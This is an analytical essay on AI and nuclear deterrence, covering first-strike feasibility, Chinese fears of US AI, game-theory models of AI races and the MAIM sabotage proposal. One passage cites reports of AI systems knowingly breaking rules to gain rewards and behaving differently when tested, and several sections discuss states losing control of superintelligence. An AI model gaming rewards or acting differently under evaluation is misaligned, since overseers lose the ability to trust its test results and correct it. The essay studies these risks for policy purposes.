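An intrusion can be dangerous even if nobody intends a first strike. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* described proposals in September 2026 by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such networks. Jiang would also forbid AI systems to attack them on their own, and he proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. These measures might prevent an accident from starting a war, but they would do little to stop a government that had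 decided to attack.

### Intercepting what is launched

AI could help a missile defence distinguish warheads from decoys, predict their paths and choose targets faster. But the software would need examples to learn from, and rivals control much of what their missile tests reveal. They could hide how their decoys behave or stage tests that would train the software to make mistakes.

Rivals could also bypass missile defences, as Russia intends to do with its underwater drone. Fearon suggests that states facing a near-perfect shield might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the enemy's country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. This would be a desperate measure, because a government that found a foreign bomb in one of its cities might go to war, and the bomb's owner could easily lose control of it. Still, the possibility means that even a perfect missile defence would not bring absolute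 security.

### What cheaper weapons could change

Many of these obstacles would shrink if the attacker could afford far more of everything. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed case that AI could bring this about:

1. A disarming first strike has been too expensive to prepare, but it is not physically impossible.
2. Much of the price of military equipment pays for intellectual work, such as design, testing and paperwork.
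3. AI could do most of this work and cut the cost of equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s.
4. A rival with much weaker AI would go on paying the old prices.
5. The leader could therefore build sensors, missiles and interceptors faster than the rival could offset them.

The leader would first use a large constellation of radar satellites to look for mobile launchers and the wakes of moving submarines. Other satellites would use lasers to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow the submarines they found. The leader's own submarines could fire missiles on low paths that travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving the rival little time to launch on warning. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles the rival still managed to launch.

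Pimpale illustrates the economics of missile defence with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. The leader has to spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends, so the rival has the advantage. If the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, the leader spends only ten cents for every dollar its rival spends. Real missiles and interceptors cost far more, but the argument depends on the ratio between their prices.

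This example requires a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall. The table shows how much the leader would spend on interceptors for each dollar the rival spent on missiles, assuming that each missile carries one warhead and that decoys cost nothing.

| Price of an interceptor | One per missile | Four per missile | Four per object, with ten decoys per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
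| $10 million | $10 | $40 | $440 |
| $1 million | $1 | $4 | $44 |
| $100,000 | $0.10 | $0.40 | $4.40 |

If costs fall tenfold, the leader will at best spend as much on stopping missiles as its rival spends on building them. Even a hundredfold fall would leave the leader spending more than its rival if it cannot recognise decoys. Interceptors in orbit could strike missiles before they release decoys. But the American Physical Society's estimate implies that each missile would take about 1,600 interceptors, so stopping a $1 million missile would cost $160 million even at $100,000 per interceptor. This cost disadvantage would matter less if AI also made the leader's economy many times larger than its rival's.

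Pimpale's own evidence shows how hard even a tenfold fall in costs would be. He reports that at two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, sales and administration take 21 to 22 per cent, and producing and launching rockets takes the other 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research, sales and administration for nothing, total costs would still be a third to a half of what they are now. For total costs to fall to a tenth, production and launch costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

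Pimpale thinks production costs could fall substantially because the cost of components also includes intellectual work. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars. This argument is persuasive for specialised parts made in small numbers, but much less so for metal, fuel and launches.

The fourth step, in which the rival's costs stay the same, is the most doubtful because American leads in AI have been short. If Chinese engineers get the same savings a year later, the ratio returns to roughly where it was. The leader would need to be several years ahead or face a rival that could not use AI well. It would also have to overcome every part of the rival's force at about the same time. The United States comes much closer to meeting these conditions against North Korea than against China or Russia.

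The sensors might also miss submarines, because laser light fades quickly in seawater and submarines can go deeper than 200 metres. Pimpale's case is therefore strongest for mobile launchers and weakest for submarines, which could carry out a devastating retaliation on their own.

He also thinks a leading state would have no reason to accept a treaty limiting its satellites or interceptors, since only the laggard would gain. This is too pessimistic, because the leader would face years of danger before its system was ready. A frightened rival might attack or prepare its forces to launch at the slightest warning. The United States agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 even though its technology was probably ahead of the Soviet Union's.

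### Why a disarming strike may stay out of reach

Fearon's objections would apply even if the equipment were cheap. His point that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike matters more in a larger plan, because each added satellite, drone or missile is another part that can fail.

An attacker could test part of the plan in secret, however. It could have its software predict where each launcher will be and compare the predictions with later satellite images, for months if necessary. Its leaders might then have good reason to trust the software. But the comparison would not reveal launchers that the satellites had never seen, or show whether the attacker could destroy every weapon at once.

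A defender can also make its forces unpredictable. If a commander tosses a coin in private to decide where a launcher goes, no amount of intelligence can predict the result. The enemy could still watch the launcher move, so the defender must also prevent that. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to shuffle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. Ronald Reagan cancelled it, partly because of opposition in Nevada and Utah, where the shelters would have been built. Submarines could move to places that enemy navies cannot reach. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

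Edward Geist of RAND goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises his argument, combining data from many sensors to locate every weapon may be computationally intractable, meaning no computer could do it in a useful time. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys, and AI can help design the deception.

Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist, and his caution is reasonable, because proofs that a problem is intractable usually rest on unproven assumptions and concern the hardest cases. An attacker might face easier cases or manage with an approximate answer. Geist's point about missing information is stronger, since a faster computer will not find a submarine in the data if no sensor detected it.

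Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less certain than Fearon that deterrence will survive, but they think old technology may protect it. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and missiles can work with 1950s-style electronics. An AI system cannot hack a device that has no computer or connection. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the radios and launch orders used with such weapons are easier targets.

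They also point out that nuclear deterrence mainly protects a state's own territory. A state with AGI might therefore win wars in third countries without attacking its nuclear rivals' homelands. If the United States lost the AI race and kept its second-strike capability, it would lose much of its power abroad but could still defend itself.

### A breakthrough too fast to answer

Nearly all these arguments assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how quickly progress in AI becomes a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes first, an attack might succeed before those states adapt. Fearon was writing in 2025, before the acceleration in AI research that Amodei has since described, so this possibility deserves more weight now.

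A rival's time to respond depends largely on whether the breakthrough requires new hardware. The rival would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors going into orbit and would probably have years to respond. It might not notice if the United States used better software to find launchers in the data it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks this could create a more dangerous period, because a state that does not know its launchers are visible has no reason to hide them better.

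Such a breakthrough would threaten some states more than others. It could reveal launchers in images that existing satellites take, but it could not supply missing data about submarines, so Russia could probably still retaliate from the sea. China has weaker submarines and keeps most of its warheads in storage, so a sudden advance could leave it vulnerable, especially in peacetime, and North Korea would be even more vulnerable.

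A threatened government that did notice could take some precautions within days, such as sending submarines to sea, dispersing its launchers and putting warheads on missiles. These steps need no advanced AI, but they make accidents more likely and could alarm the other side.

Fearon compares arguments from sudden breakthroughs to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. Someone proposes that AGI will take over a rival's command network, and Fearon answers that the rival can disconnect it. The other person then says that AGI will brainwash the people who run the network. His general reply is that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy offers protection. Racing to build it first would make no sense either, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The only rational course would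 be to destroy all work on it everywhere.

The reply is persuasive against claims of unlimited powers, but it does not answer the narrower worry about software. AI can already find trucks in satellite images to some extent, and one can suppose that it will suddenly get much better at this without inventing new rules. In that case, the attacker's doubt would be China's main protection. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would then risk American cities by acting on it. Most presidents probably would not in peacetime, but one who thought China was about to launch anyway might.

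### What Chinese researchers fear

*China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey that *The New York Times* published on 23 November, for which its correspondent Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. Many of the Chinese authors fear that AI will help the United States find, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst quoted in udn's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, said China fears that American forces could attack as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move.

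Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. They were describing a scenario, not an existing system. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* explains that the technologies would speed up the work before the order to fire, and that humans would still make the decision.

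Rough arithmetic shows why the delay matters for mobile launchers. Suppose, as before, that a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres. The attacker sees the launcher once, decides, and fires. The table gives the fewest warheads that could cover everywhere the launcher might have gone.

| Time to decide | Missile arrives in 30 minutes | Missile arrives in 10 minutes |
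|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 64 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 36 | 12 |
| 90 seconds | 18 | 3 |

Together, faster decisions and faster missiles cut the number of warheads needed for the attack to about one-twentieth. But a president who had planned a first strike would make the main decision in advance, and officers would only have to update the targets. The 90 seconds would matter more in a war already under way, when launchers appeared without warning. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres also could not reach some of China's inland bases from the open ocean.

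The survey is good evidence of what worries Chinese researchers, but not of what American AI can do. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) stresses that the survey does not show AI can already locate Chinese missiles, particularly mobile or hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers may also have an interest in describing threats that justify larger budgets.

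In February, SIPRI published a broader study by Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, which compares official documents with technical and media reports from the three countries. Saalman found that Chinese analyses draw heavily on Western writing and American advances. Some of the fear may therefore reflect American claims, although a government can have good reason to take a rival's ambitions seriously. China is pursuing many of the same capabilities, including AI in missile guidance, radars and satellites.

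One of the reports Saalman discusses, from Tsinghua University in 2018, argued that AI could cause trouble just by weakening the belief that a state can retaliate, even without destroying its second strike. According to the report, a defender could attack or deceive the enemy's sensors, but each side's countermeasures would deepen the security dilemma. Leaders might end up having to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. The report also described some benefits. Better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information about a rival's intentions, and states could harden their silos.

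Chinese experts, like American ones, disagree about the danger. A 2021 commentary in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy China's means of retaliation. Other Chinese scholars answer that drones with conventional explosives cannot break hardened silos and cannot easily reach launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean. *China Brief* found a similar split over whether underwater drones could cover enough sea to be useful. The sceptics are probably right about present drones, but military planners have to allow for the possibility that future drones could threaten these forces.

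### How fear alone can make war more likely

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do. A state that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent has the same reasons to act as one that really is about to lose it.

China once protected its small arsenal by keeping its size secret, according to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. It responded to better American detection by adding mobile missiles and submarines. It has since built its silos, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. Many Chinese nuclear experts believe that mutual vulnerability makes both arms races and nuclear war less likely, according to the Carnegie Endowment. By that reasoning, more Chinese missiles restore stability, though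 American planners may respond by adding their own. *The New York Times* suggests that worry about AI could make China less willing to limit its arsenal.

Fear can also lead a government to fire sooner. Let w be the chance that a warning of attack is real, A what the government would lose by waiting if it is real, and F the harm it would do by launching if it is false. Launching looks better than waiting when

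wA > (1 − w)F, or equivalently w > F / (A + F).

Suppose F is 100. A government that expects most of its weapons to survive might put A, its loss from waiting, at 5, so it should launch only if it is more than 95 per cent sure the alarm is real. A government that expects to lose its whole force might put A at 50, which lowers the threshold to 67 per cent. The alarm in the earlier crisis example had a 79 per cent chance of being real. The first government would wait for a second sensor, but the second would launch because it feared a rival's AI, even if that AI did not exist.

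The Pentagon thinks China is building the sensors it would need to launch on warning. Goldstein and Salib expect states that fear losing their ability to retaliate to consider more extreme measures, such as letting more people order a launch or building systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. They also imagine a weak state threatening to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory. That threat would probably be hard to carry out, because in most models nuclear winter is caused by soot from burning cities. The other measures are feasible, and each would make an accidental war more likely.

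Lalwani advises governments to be careful when they talk about racing to build a wonder weapon, since rivals may believe them. Limits on hardware would reassure China more than careful language would, because China can count satellites and interceptors but cannot inspect the software that analyses their data.

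## Whether racing for AI serves a state's own interest

Even if a lead in AI could bring dominance, racing for it could still be a mistake, because the race might start a war and the winner might be unable to control the AI it had built. Whether a state should race also depends on what it expects its rival to do, so researchers have used game theory to study the choice.

### Two games with different answers

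Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The tables show A's payoffs, where higher numbers are better. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state's best outcome is to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, state A does better by racing whatever state B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. In a trust dilemma, a state does worse by racing alone than it would if both held back.

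| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 1 |

This is the Stag Hunt that Jervis used to explain the security dilemma. A should race only if it thinks B is likely to. If r is the chance that B holds back, A should hold back when

10r > 2r + (1 − r), or r > 1/9.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use payoffs of this kind and argue that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They think racing is so dangerous that even imperfect monitoring could give each side enough confidence to hold back. But, as in Jervis's version, the threshold rises if holding back alone would be disastrous. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 0, r must exceed 86 per cent. Katzke and Futerman count being at a rival's mercy among the worst things that can happen to a state, so an agreement would probably need better monitoring than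 they suggest.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. These beliefs make racing attractive, but Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the AI project is finished, and it may hope to keep the fighting limited. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to work in secret, but huge data centres and their power consumption are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race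 would be too close to leave time for safety. Good security against spies does not remove the danger, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of the AI system. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the state that built it. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop and test methods of control.

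The third danger is concentrated power. Whichever company, official or agency controlled the system would have the same advantage over the country's own citizens that the state had over foreigners. The United States could therefore lose its democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival.

A state benefits from winning only if it gets past all three dangers. If it had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each one, it would succeed about half the time.

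Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against people who expect a decisive advantage, because it uses their own premises. They acknowledge that it does not apply to a government that wants only a modest lead. Their prediction of war is the least certain part. American leaders decided in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear programme, though a rival's superintelligence might threaten to disarm the United States in a way the Chinese bomb did not.

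One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how racing could still be rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it will race. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

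Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. That distinction looks weak now that the leading companies sell their most advanced models to the public. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about arms control for AI in general, arguing that AI's civilian and military uses are so similar and so widespread that inspectors would have to see too many of a state's secrets. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same volume, suggests accounting for computing power instead. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so if a state showed how it used most of its chips, the computing power left unexplained might be too small to matter.

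### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance scholar, reaches a bleaker conclusion in a model he first posted in December 2025. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, an attack costs I and has a chance p of disarming the enemy, which wins a prize V. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. A state that waits gets 0, so attacking pays only if the prize exceeds

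V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than about 122 when the attack has a 90 per cent chance of success, and more than 9,100 when it has a 10 per cent chance. More destructive retaliation deters attack by raising this threshold, V*.

In the AI race, p is the chance that the AI is safe and D is the harm if it is not. The first state to deploy AGI takes the whole prize, but uncontrolled AI harms both states equally. The payoffs are

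- for the state that deploys first, pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the other state, −(1 − p)D.

The harm D is the same in both lines, so deploying first is better than coming second whenever V > I/p, however large D is. With the same numbers, a state whose AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe deploys for a prize of just over 11, although the risk is worth taking only for a prize above 122. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region.

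If the prize is 50, the first state to deploy can expect 45 − 100 − 10 = −65, and the other can expect −100. Each would rather deploy first than second, but both would be better off with the 0 they would get if neither deployed. A larger D widens the suicide region because it raises the prize needed to justify the risk without changing the prize at which a state deploys.

The harm drops out only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, its rival will immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. This assumption can be relaxed by letting q be the chance that the rival does so. Deploying first then pays when

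V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D) / p.

| Chance that the rival deploys if a state waits | Prize needed if the AI is 90% likely to be safe | Prize needed if it is 10% likely to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Tan's AI race) | 11 | 100 |
| 90% | 22 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 67 | 4,600 |
| 0% (Tan's nuclear standoff) | 122 | 9,100 |

If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back, a state has to count the harm from unsafe AI again. If the AI is probably unsafe, that chance also makes the prize needed to justify racing ten times larger. The contrast with nuclear weapons is also less sharp than Tan suggests, because his nuclear formula assumes that waiting is safe, and a leader in a severe crisis may fear that the enemy is about to strike.

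Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Both models may be right, in which case an agreement is much easier to reach early than near the end of the race.

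Waiting could be worthwhile even late in the race, because in Tan's own model AI becomes safer with more research. If one state's delay led its rival to deploy later, with a system 95 per cent likely to be safe rather than 90 per cent, the expected harm would fall from 100 to 50.

Beliefs about a rival's competence can make the race worse. If a state thinks its own AI is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 per cent, it believes that letting the rival deploy first would raise the risk of an unsafe AI from 10 to 20 per cent, and so increase the expected harm. It should therefore deploy first even if it expects no benefit from the AI itself. This means that people who are very worried about AI can have the strongest reason to race, if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

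Tan's main remedies are to require developers to post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy AI without a safety certificate, and to share the prize between winner and loser. In the example, sharing would align the race with the two states' joint interest only if the loser received about 48 per cent of the prize, or nearly 50 per cent if the AI was probably unsafe. A company could promise to give away that much of its profits, but a state could hardly make a credible promise to share military supremacy.

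### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published a more hopeful model in May. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four variables determine what is best for them:

- the capability gap, which is how far one state is ahead
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
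- the cost C of uncontrolled superintelligence, compared with a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ.

A state can win safely and receive a payoff of 1, lose safely and receive 1 − W, or suffer a catastrophe worth −C. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses develops AI more slowly but avoids this risk.

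If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))L − 1,

where L is its chance of losing if both pause. If its rival races, pausing is still best when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)L − 1.

For two equally capable states, L is one half, and the formulas give the following results.

| | Both race | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
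| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

The middle column shows the trust dilemma. The case for a pause is stronger when the winner gains a smaller advantage, because losing does less harm, and when uncertainty is greater, because cutting corners has less effect on who wins.

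When the states are unequal, the one behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both paused, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader should pause whatever its rival does if C is above about 1, but the rival should keep racing unless C is above about 3.7. On these figures, the United States might have good reason to slow down before China did.

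A pause would be harder in practice than in the model, where a state that pauses still develops superintelligence, slowly and with perfect safety, and so can still win the race. A real moratorium would delay superintelligence for everyone, and no amount of research could guarantee that the system was safe.

The result also depends heavily on how leaders compare catastrophe with defeat. If the winner takes everything, the value of a safe loss, C, is 0. A leader who thinks domination by China would be as bad as losing control of AI would set C at 0 and race. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed a similar view. A leader who thinks a country can recover from defeat but not from extinction would set C much higher.

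Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger. Their evidence includes expert petitions, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This shows growing concern, but President Trump has since prioritized staying ahead of China over slowing down.

### Being overtaken, provoking war and losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) adds the danger of losing control of AI to the older dangers of arms races. A state that starts a race may lose it. If China is not yet racing for superintelligence, an American sprint to beat it could prompt it to start.

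Rendall and colleagues are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman in warning of a preventive attack. They note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that a cyberattack might not stop a project, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think a government might still risk an attack if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. War could also start through miscalculation. AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side might overestimate its chances in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

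Losing control of its AI would defeat a state's purpose in racing, because a state has dominance only if its forces do what it wants. Rendall and colleagues point to recent incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to get the rewards they were trained to seek. Advanced systems can also often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result, so good test results are less reassuring than they look. These incidents show that developers cannot yet reliably control the systems they have, though they do not prove that superintelligence would turn on its owners.

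Like Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack before the United States finished and that the United States could then pressure China into accepting its safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use the extra time for safety.

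One recommendation is that countries share methods of keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so a country can benefit from sharing even without a treaty. But AI that follows orders more reliably is also a better weapon, so governments may keep some of the best methods secret.

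### Whether China is racing

In a trust dilemma, the United States should race if it believes China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race, and no public Chinese effort to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China.

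Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* supports this view. It reports that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and building AI into machines, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) describes China's strategy as built around long-term development. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

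The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees, arguing that AGI is central to Chinese policy. The state builds computing centres and funds research, and expects companies to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that the two countries are in a race to AGI and that China's government shares the aim.

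China's new five-year plan is weaker evidence of a Chinese push for AGI than it first appears. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first important national policy document to mention AGI, but the plan spends less than half a sentence on exploring ways to develop it. Contributors to an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, point out that the Chinese phrase translated as AGI has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may only mean "general-purpose AI".

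Chinese companies may be moving closer to a race. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) thinks they now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. But one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to fully train itself, which would be a step towards rapidly self-improving AI.

The Chinese authorities also recognise the danger. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), China's internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might one day compete with humanity for control. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and Mint found that China wants to catch up with the United States first.

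The evidence fits a country trying hard to catch up in useful AI better than one staking everything on reaching superintelligence first. An agreement may therefore be possible, but this does not make American restraint safe, because if the United States stopped, a rival that is catching up could overtake it.

### Whether a faster arrival would be safer

Nearly all these writers treat speed as a danger, but Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than approaching it slowly. During a long approach, states know that their rivals are making progress but not how much, so they may assume the worst. She blames similar uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

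Kreps thinks that AGI, once it arrived, could help leaders avoid such mistakes. It could simulate how an enemy would react to a blockade, for example, and give both sides similar forecasts. Her argument requires some openness about test results and computing power, so that governments can follow one another's progress. She admits that a state might put itself at a disadvantage if it were open and its rival kept secrets.

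The nuclear comparison only weakly supports her conclusion. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War, the Berlin Wall crisis and the Cuban missile crisis all came later. Relations between the superpowers became more stable as each acquired a secure second strike and accepted that the other had one. If only one country had AGI, its rival would have no such protection.

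Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues the opposite without naming Kreps. He says a fast race encourages companies and states to cut corners. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. In 2023 companies sometimes held a new model back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers typically had only a few days to a few weeks. Some of the change could be because testers had become more experienced, but companies were also releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

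Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. It has not brought the openness that Kreps considers necessary, because companies still use their strongest models internally before outsiders can examine them.

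Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another so quickly that fighting escalates before leaders understand what is happening. Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting* reports that, according to American officials, the United States and China have agreed to set up an AI hotline for warnings about dangerous or uncontrolled systems. The hotline could help with a problem that develops over hours, but Brundage thinks hotlines may be too slow for a flash war unless governments have prepared for such a war.

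## Deterring a bid for AI dominance by threat of sabotage

A race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people at nearly all cognitive work, could give a rival reason to attack, but fear of that attack might keep states from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (who then ran the data company Scale AI) based a strategy on this idea and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to become the only one with superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

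### The proposal

The case for MAIM has five premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. A state that lost control of superintelligence could destroy its rivals along with itself.
3. Rivals would therefore rather risk a conflict than let such a project finish.
4. They could disrupt it, because it needs huge data centres, scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.
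5. The state running the project would rather hold back than lose it or fight a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, observe that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is the commitment problem again, since nobody could hold the United States to its word once it was so much stronger.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt premise 1, because rivals might stay close behind, steal the leading model or protect their nuclear forces. The evidence on submarines and command networks supports them, at least for Russia. But premise 3 depends on what leaders fear, and they may fear domination even if it is unlikely. Premise 5 is weaker. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an American president who slowed AI down because China threatened to attack would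 look weak at home, even if slowing down was right.

The responses would start small. A rival could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run or damage chips. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and finally fire missiles at data centres. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* includes energy infrastructure among the targets. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the last steps include attacks on things unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to stop. A defender of MAIM, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, says that even theft can count as sabotage because copying a rival's best model narrows the gap.

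Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that part of this already exists. States can spy on one another's AI companies and attack their data centres, and they need no treaty to do so. The three then recommend measures to make the situation less dangerous:

- Governments should tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate.
- They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
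- They should avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as a bid for dominance.
- They should open their data centres to inspection, with AI helping the inspectors.

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs prediction and recommendation, and the defender who replied to them conceded that it could have been clearer. The distinction matters because being able to sabotage a rival does not by itself produce a stable balance. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, governments have not already made such threats or attacks. Secret sabotage might have gone unnoticed, but neither the United States nor China has publicly threatened to destroy the other's AI projects, even though AI has begun to speed up its own development.

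The idea has followers in Washington. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the United States should do if China builds AGI first. Stokes suggests infiltration and cyberattack, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. Under MAIM, China would be justified in the same circumstances, but few American officials are likely to accept that.

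### How the threat differs from a nuclear one

| | Mutual nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | The attacker's cities and industry | At first, only the AI project |
| When the response comes | After an attack | Before the rival gains its advantage |
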